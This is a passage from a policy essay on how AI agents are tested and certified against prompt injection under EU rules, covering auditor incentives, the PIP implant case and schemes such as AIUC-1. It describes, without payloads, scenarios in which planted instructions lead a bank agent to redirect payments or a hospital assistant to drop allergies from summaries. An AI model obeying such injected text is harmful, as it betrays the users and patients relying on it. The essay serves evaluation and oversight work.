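Continuous testing detects changes soonest, but its results depend heavily on the automated attacker. If a manufacturer trains the bank agent against the same attacker that it uses for monitoring, the results may stay excellent while outsiders find new attacks that work. The test may also run on a standard copy of the product that lacks the bank's own tools and settings. A testing system that also defends the product gives attackers another target, a risk that Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges.

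Frequent testing also makes it more likely that at least one attack will succeed by chance. Suppose the success rate of attacks on the bank agent stays at 0.1%. A test of 300 independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of recording at least one success. If the manufacturer repeated the test every month, that chance would rise to about 97% over the year. The manufacturer should deal with every attack that works, but a buyer should not treat the first success as proof that the agent has become less secure. To compare rounds meaningfully, the buyer needs the success rate from each one and its statistical uncertainty.

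Events can also prompt a retest. SCHUTZWERK recommends reviewing security-relevant changes before each release, and Mayoral-Vilches also wants reassessment after major changes in the threat environment. For the bank agent, a manufacturer could run the check with a completely deceived model at every release, because it is automatic and cheap. It could repeat the injection tests whenever the model, system prompt or tools change, and hire a skilled team once a year and whenever someone publishes an attack that defeats similar products. Someone would have to decide which published attacks are serious enough to require a retest, and a manufacturer that pays for the retest has a financial reason to dismiss them.

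## What an independent assessor adds

The case for outside assessment rests on four premises:

1. Manufacturers have reasons to overlook faults in their own products.
2. An outside assessor has fewer such reasons.
3. The assessor has the skills to find the faults.
4. The assessor has enough access and time to use those skills.

If all four hold, an outside assessor should find more faults than a manufacturer using internal control. Much of the evidence comes from other fields, including pollution control and breast implants.

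### How manufacturers judge their own products

The bank agent's manufacturer loses sales if it delays a launch to fix a weakness, while its customers may bear most of the loss from a successful attack. The manufacturer can get a good test result without lying, by choosing attacks that it expects the agent to resist and stopping once the figures look acceptable.

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) shows how much room self-assessment leaves for such choices. The team rebuilt an emotion-recognition model from an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression, and assessed it using a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The model picked the right one of four emotions about 54% of the time. Further tests showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above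 the 25% it would have if it rated all four equally likely. The team then built a larger model, trained it on more varied data, raised accuracy to 68% and confidence to 79%, and concluded that the new model passed.

A maker that runs the right tests can therefore find serious faults without outside help. However, the team assessed only reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six dimensions, so it did not examine safety and security. It left out other dimensions that it had also rated as medium risk because it lacked time. It also passed the model on fairness even though accuracy was 46% for people aged 70 and over, compared with more than 68% for younger groups. It explained that it could not find more training data and that older people were not the installation's main audience.

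The researchers disclosed all of this. A company with a launch date could make the same choices and record them in a technical file that no outsider reads. Since no outside assessor examined the model, the experiment cannot show that one would have been stricter.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The best evidence on assessors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Auditors needed technical qualifications and new approval every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than taking the measurements usually cost.

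Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly selected half of 473 plants for a scheme with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of measurement and a modest profit.
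- An independent agency repeated a random sample of the measurements without warning. Each had a 20% chance of selection.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. The new scheme reduced these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from switching to more honest firms. The plants also cut their emissions, especially the dirtiest ones, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

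The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, an important similarity to Gujarat's old system. The Act bars the body from tying its assessors' pay to their results, but the body still earns more if manufacturers come back. European assessors may be much more honest than the auditors in Gujarat, since they have international reputations to protect and must tell other notified bodies when they refuse a certificate. The 29% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often European assessors are wrong.

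Leniency is also harder to detect in a prompt injection test than in a pollution test, where a second measurement at the same chimney can expose a false reading. An assessor of the bank agent could try 50 old attacks and truthfully report that none succeeded. If a second team's attacks then succeeded, the first assessor could say that the second team was more skilled or had more time. Repeat tests would expose leniency only if both teams had to meet the same requirements for skill, time and access.

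The EU has adopted something like Gujarat's first reform for a few AI systems, mainly biometric systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Under Article 75(1e), which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in July 2026, the AI Office is responsible for assessing these systems. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the body performs badly. This should make it harder for providers to shop for a lenient assessor. But the provider still pays the body directly, and the article does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the tests.

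The new procedure excludes AI in medical devices, so it would not apply to the hospital assistant if that assistant is a medical device. It would not apply to the bank agent either, because it is not high-risk.

### The breast-implant case

Between 2002 and 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with an unauthorised gel. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's implants. In 2021, the Aix-en-Provence appeal court upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women. It rejected claims from another 6,205 because their documents did not prove they had received the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

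TÜV Rheinland says it was also a victim, and the French criminal courts agreed. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company explains that PIP gave its auditors extensive paperwork about the authorised gel and concealed all evidence of the unauthorised one. It argues that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products", and cites a 2017 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records.

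The same judgment requires a notified body to take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not comply, according to Jones Day (2019). The French courts concluded that TÜV had such evidence. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the appeal court pointed to an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of authorised gel PIP bought and the number of implants it made.

Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, definitively confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. TÜV stresses that the court overturned all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the case to another court in Lyon. Both accounts can be true, because a court can confirm a failure and still send back the question of its consequences. In *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), the court found that the appeal judges had contradicted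 themselves about dates. They had blamed TÜV for PIP's use of the CE marking from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and, on their own findings, an audit in November 2004 should have revealed the discrepancy.

The courts faulted TÜV for missing a warning sign, not for taking a bribe, so even an honest assessor can fail if it examines only what the manufacturer chooses to present. The bank agent's manufacturer could commit a similar fraud by submitting a version that runs on a highly resistant language model and then selling one with a cheaper model. Testing the submitted version would not reveal the switch, but an assessor might notice it by comparing the model developer's bills to the manufacturer with the number of invoices the manufacturer's customers process.

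Liability gives assessors a reason to look for such discrepancies. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) describes two French rulings from 2024 under which a certifier can be liable for not making unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. But liability is slow to take effect. In January 2026, nearly 16 years after the breast implant fraud came to light, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Until then, French courts had awarded the victims only advances on their compensation.

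A bank that lost money to prompt injection might find it harder to sue an assessor than the claimants in the PIP case did. They could point to purchase records that did not match PIP's output, but the bank would have to persuade a court that a competent assessor would have thought of a particular attack.

### AIUC-1 and its owner's insurance business

AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-funded start-up, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes an unusual concentration of roles. AIUC writes the requirements, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Separate auditors collect evidence and write the reports, but AIUC accredits them and the vendor chooses among them.

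Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this arrangement with credit rating agencies, which take payment from the companies they rate. That model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He reports that AIUC's founders say their insurance business creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC would lose money if agents it certified later caused losses.

The founders' reply is partly persuasive, because a tester that pays for its mistakes has more reason to be careful than the old auditors in Gujarat. But it holds only if the vendor buys the insurance, AIUC keeps a substantial share of the risk, and the policy covers the losses that an attack causes. If a vendor took only the certificate, AIUC could collect its fee and pay nothing when a fraudster redirected a bank's payments. An insurer can also profit from a weak agent by charging a higher premium, which would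 not help a bank that reads the certificate as evidence of strong security.

### Whether assessors have the right skills

Governments check assessors' competence mainly through accreditation, in which a national body confirms that an assessor meets international standards for its kind of work. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that those standards suit the AI Act well. Four staff members of Germany's accreditation body wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

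Most of the relevant procedures call for ISO/IEC 17065, the product-certification standard, which covers both technical and organisational assessment. In some others, the preferred standard is for auditors of management systems. That standard alone would not ensure that an assessor could judge a technical product, but European accreditation bodies also require product knowledge.

This finding concerns how well procedures match standards. Jacobs and colleagues did not test whether accredited assessors can break an AI agent. An assessor may follow its procedures consistently, keep excellent records and still have nobody on its staff who is good at writing prompt injections. The members of the public who broke all 13 models in Gray Swan's competition needed no accreditation. A notified body could hire people like them, and a bank should ask who will carry out the attacks and what systems they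 have broken before.

France's rules for Cyber Resilience Act assessors are more detailed. Clubic, a French technology news site, reports that assessors must carry out technical tests under the standard for testing laboratories. Staff and subcontractors must have specific skills from a framework published by the EU's cybersecurity agency. The rules also assign a test method, such as the Common Criteria, to each category of product. They cover six families of products, from smartcards to industrial systems, but not AI agents, and a laboratory skilled at attacking smartcards may have no experience with language models.

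### Access and time

The manufacturer has the source code and the system prompt, and can test them every working day. An outside assessor has only the access and time that the procedure and the contract provide, so it will rarely do more testing than a diligent manufacturer could. Its advantage is that it can run tests that the manufacturer did not think of, or whose results the manufacturer did not want to know.

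Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessor of an AI system needs to examine the system, the organisation behind it and how both change over time. A single inspection is not enough when a system's behaviour is hard to predict. They mainly criticise the original AI Act for relying on procedures from older laws for AI in regulated products, some of which examine the product but not the manufacturer's quality management. The Commission's proposed amendment would have added an assessment of quality management but removed the provisions on technical documentation and product tests. For some products, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without examining the AI system.

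The European Parliament and Council fixed both problems in the final text, published in the Official Journal a week after the article by Jacobs and colleagues. The final text covers both quality management and product tests, and it adds continued surveillance of the quality system. If a hospital assistant is a medical device, the assessor could therefore test how well it resists planted instructions and later check how the provider responds to new attacks. The rules for internal control, which apply to credit scoring, include no equivalent outside surveillance.

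Another change lets small companies, and some larger ones, submit simplified technical documentation on a form that notified bodies must accept. This saves money for a start-up, but the short form may omit where untrusted text enters the product and which tools the model can reach. The assessor would then have to use its power to demand further evidence.

Access to known failures is particularly valuable to an assessor. Clubic notes that assessors under the Cyber Resilience Act need to see trade secrets and sometimes unpublished security flaws. The French rules therefore require encryption and confidentiality agreements. For the bank agent, the equivalent material includes every injected text that has worked against the agent or its language model. An assessor with that list could build on earlier attacks instead of spending the first week rediscovering them.

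Time is the least certain thing an independent assessor adds. Unlike the rules for threat-led tests of banks, the Cyber Resilience Act sets no minimum length for an assessor's attack on a product, so the length will probably depend on the fee. An assessor that proposes two weeks of adaptive attacks may lose the contract to one that proposes two days, even if both are competent and honest.

### How many assessors are available

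A shortage of assessors can undermine both the quality and the independence of assessments, because busy assessors have less time for each product and manufacturers cannot easily replace a poor assessor. Medical device manufacturers have already faced such a shortage.

France published its designation rules under the Cyber Resilience Act on 21 July 2026, less than five months before the Act's target date for having enough notified bodies. An assessor in France normally needs accreditation from the national accreditation body, COFRAC, before applying to the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI.

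Clubic describes a faster transitional route, in which ANSSI can designate an assessor once COFRAC has accepted its application as ready to proceed. The assessor then has 12 months to complete its accreditation. It may carry out up to 25 evaluations in that time, but it can't issue certificates until it is accredited. This lets assessors gain experience and start on the backlog early, but a manufacturer that uses an assessor still awaiting accreditation could finish its evaluation and have to wait before selling its product.

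The first French rules cover only EU-type examinations. Rules for designating assessors for full quality assurance will follow. Full quality assurance better suits manufacturers that update their software every few weeks, so these manufacturers may have to look for an assessor in another member state.

Designation under the AI Act was also at an early stage in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that neither the British Standards Institution nor the German testing company DEKRA had announced its designation as a notified body. The Dutch accreditation body had accredited DEKRA in March to assess biometric AI, but accreditation and designation are separate steps.

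The European Parliament and Council have tried to speed up designation by letting assessors reuse documents from earlier designations under product laws. This reduces paperwork but does not increase the number of people trained to attack language models.

### What the voluntary schemes test

Buyers can use commercial schemes to get an outside assessment that the law does not require. The British Standards Institution (BSI, unrelated to the German cybersecurity agency with the same initials) launched three such schemes on 14 October 2026. The table compares them with AIUC-1.

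| Scheme | What it examines | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | More than 50 controls for AI agents, with technical tests | Covered by name |
| British Standards Institution: biometric AI | Documentation, quality management and, where applicable, model capabilities and data | Not among the reported subjects |
| British Standards Institution: language model performance | Correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and quality of summaries | Not among the reported measures |
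| British Standards Institution: AI risk management | How the developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular product | Only if the developer identifies it as a risk |

AIUC-1 is the closest match for the bank agent. It combines an annual audit with quarterly technical retests, and its controls draw on published lists of attacks against AI systems and agents. But the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. In the categories on safety and society, documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

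The British Standards Institution's performance test would be useful to a hospital because it covers the finished application, including the supplier's instructions, data and safeguards. It could show that the hospital assistant often leaves allergies out of its summaries of ordinary letters. But it would not show how much more often this happens when a letter contains a planted instruction, unless the customer asked the testers to include such letters.

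The biometric scheme follows the AI Act's procedure for notified bodies. Until the institution receives its designation, the scheme helps providers prepare for the legal assessment but does not replace it. The risk-management scheme leads to a certificate and the institution's "Mark of Trust", although it is based on two guidance documents that set no maximum attack success rate. A buyer might easily take that mark as proof that someone has tested the product by attacking it.

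### The debate over compulsory assessment

Assessors say that buyers want outside assessment and that regulators need it. Biometric Update reports that the British Standards Institution cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. The survey is evidence of demand, which matters to a company that sells assessments, but it doesn't show that validated tools are safer.

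Some assessors and their overseers want wider legal requirements. Jacobs and colleagues argue that adding AI can make a product riskier without moving it into a category that needs outside assessment, a problem they say the association of German technical inspection companies, among others, raised in 2021. They also point to a gap for custom-made medical devices. Software made for one patient can influence life-or-death treatment decisions and fall into the highest risk class, yet need no notified body, and so the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to it either. They think this is probably unintended and want legislators to correct it urgently.

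The association's members would gain business from broader requirements, but the example of custom-made devices is still convincing. Two products could expose patients to the same danger from a planted instruction, and the law would require an outside assessment of only one.

The main objection is cost, particularly for small companies. When the European Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, they described the compliance burden as "heavier than expected". They also wanted to avoid duplicate assessments. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators gave this aim too much weight compared with the risks of AI. The American banking associations that favor voluntary guidance argue more from flexibility than from cost.

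People harmed by a certified product have a different concern, because they neither choose the assessor nor see its report. Olivier Aumaître, the lawyer for the women with PIP implants, called the January 2026 judgment a turning point, according to Swissinfo. The outside assessment mattered to his clients both as a promise of safety and as a source of compensation when the implants failed. A CE marking does not remove the manufacturer's liability, but the assessor can be liable too.

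This concern makes the case for compulsory assessment stronger for the hospital assistant than for the bank agent. A large bank can test an agent, negotiate with its supplier and absorb some losses, but a patient whose allergy is missing from a summary can do none of these. Smaller banks and their customers fall in between, because these banks may lack the staff to test the agent themselves.

Requiring an outside assessment of every AI agent now would achieve little against prompt injection. Manufacturers would compete for a limited number of assessors, who could satisfy vague requirements with easy tests. The rules would first have to specify the skill, time and access the attacking team must have. Otherwise, they would mostly produce certificates that show little about whether an agent resists prompt injection.

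Random checks could be a cheaper alternative. Manufacturers would still assess ordinary products themselves, but each year authorities would select a sample and send in an outside team that the manufacturer had not chosen. In Gujarat, a one-in-five chance of a repeat measurement was part of a package that made auditors far more truthful. Those checks targeted the auditors, not the factories, so it is uncertain how similar checks would affect manufacturers of AI agents. A trial that randomly assigned some manufacturers to such checks could measure the effect.
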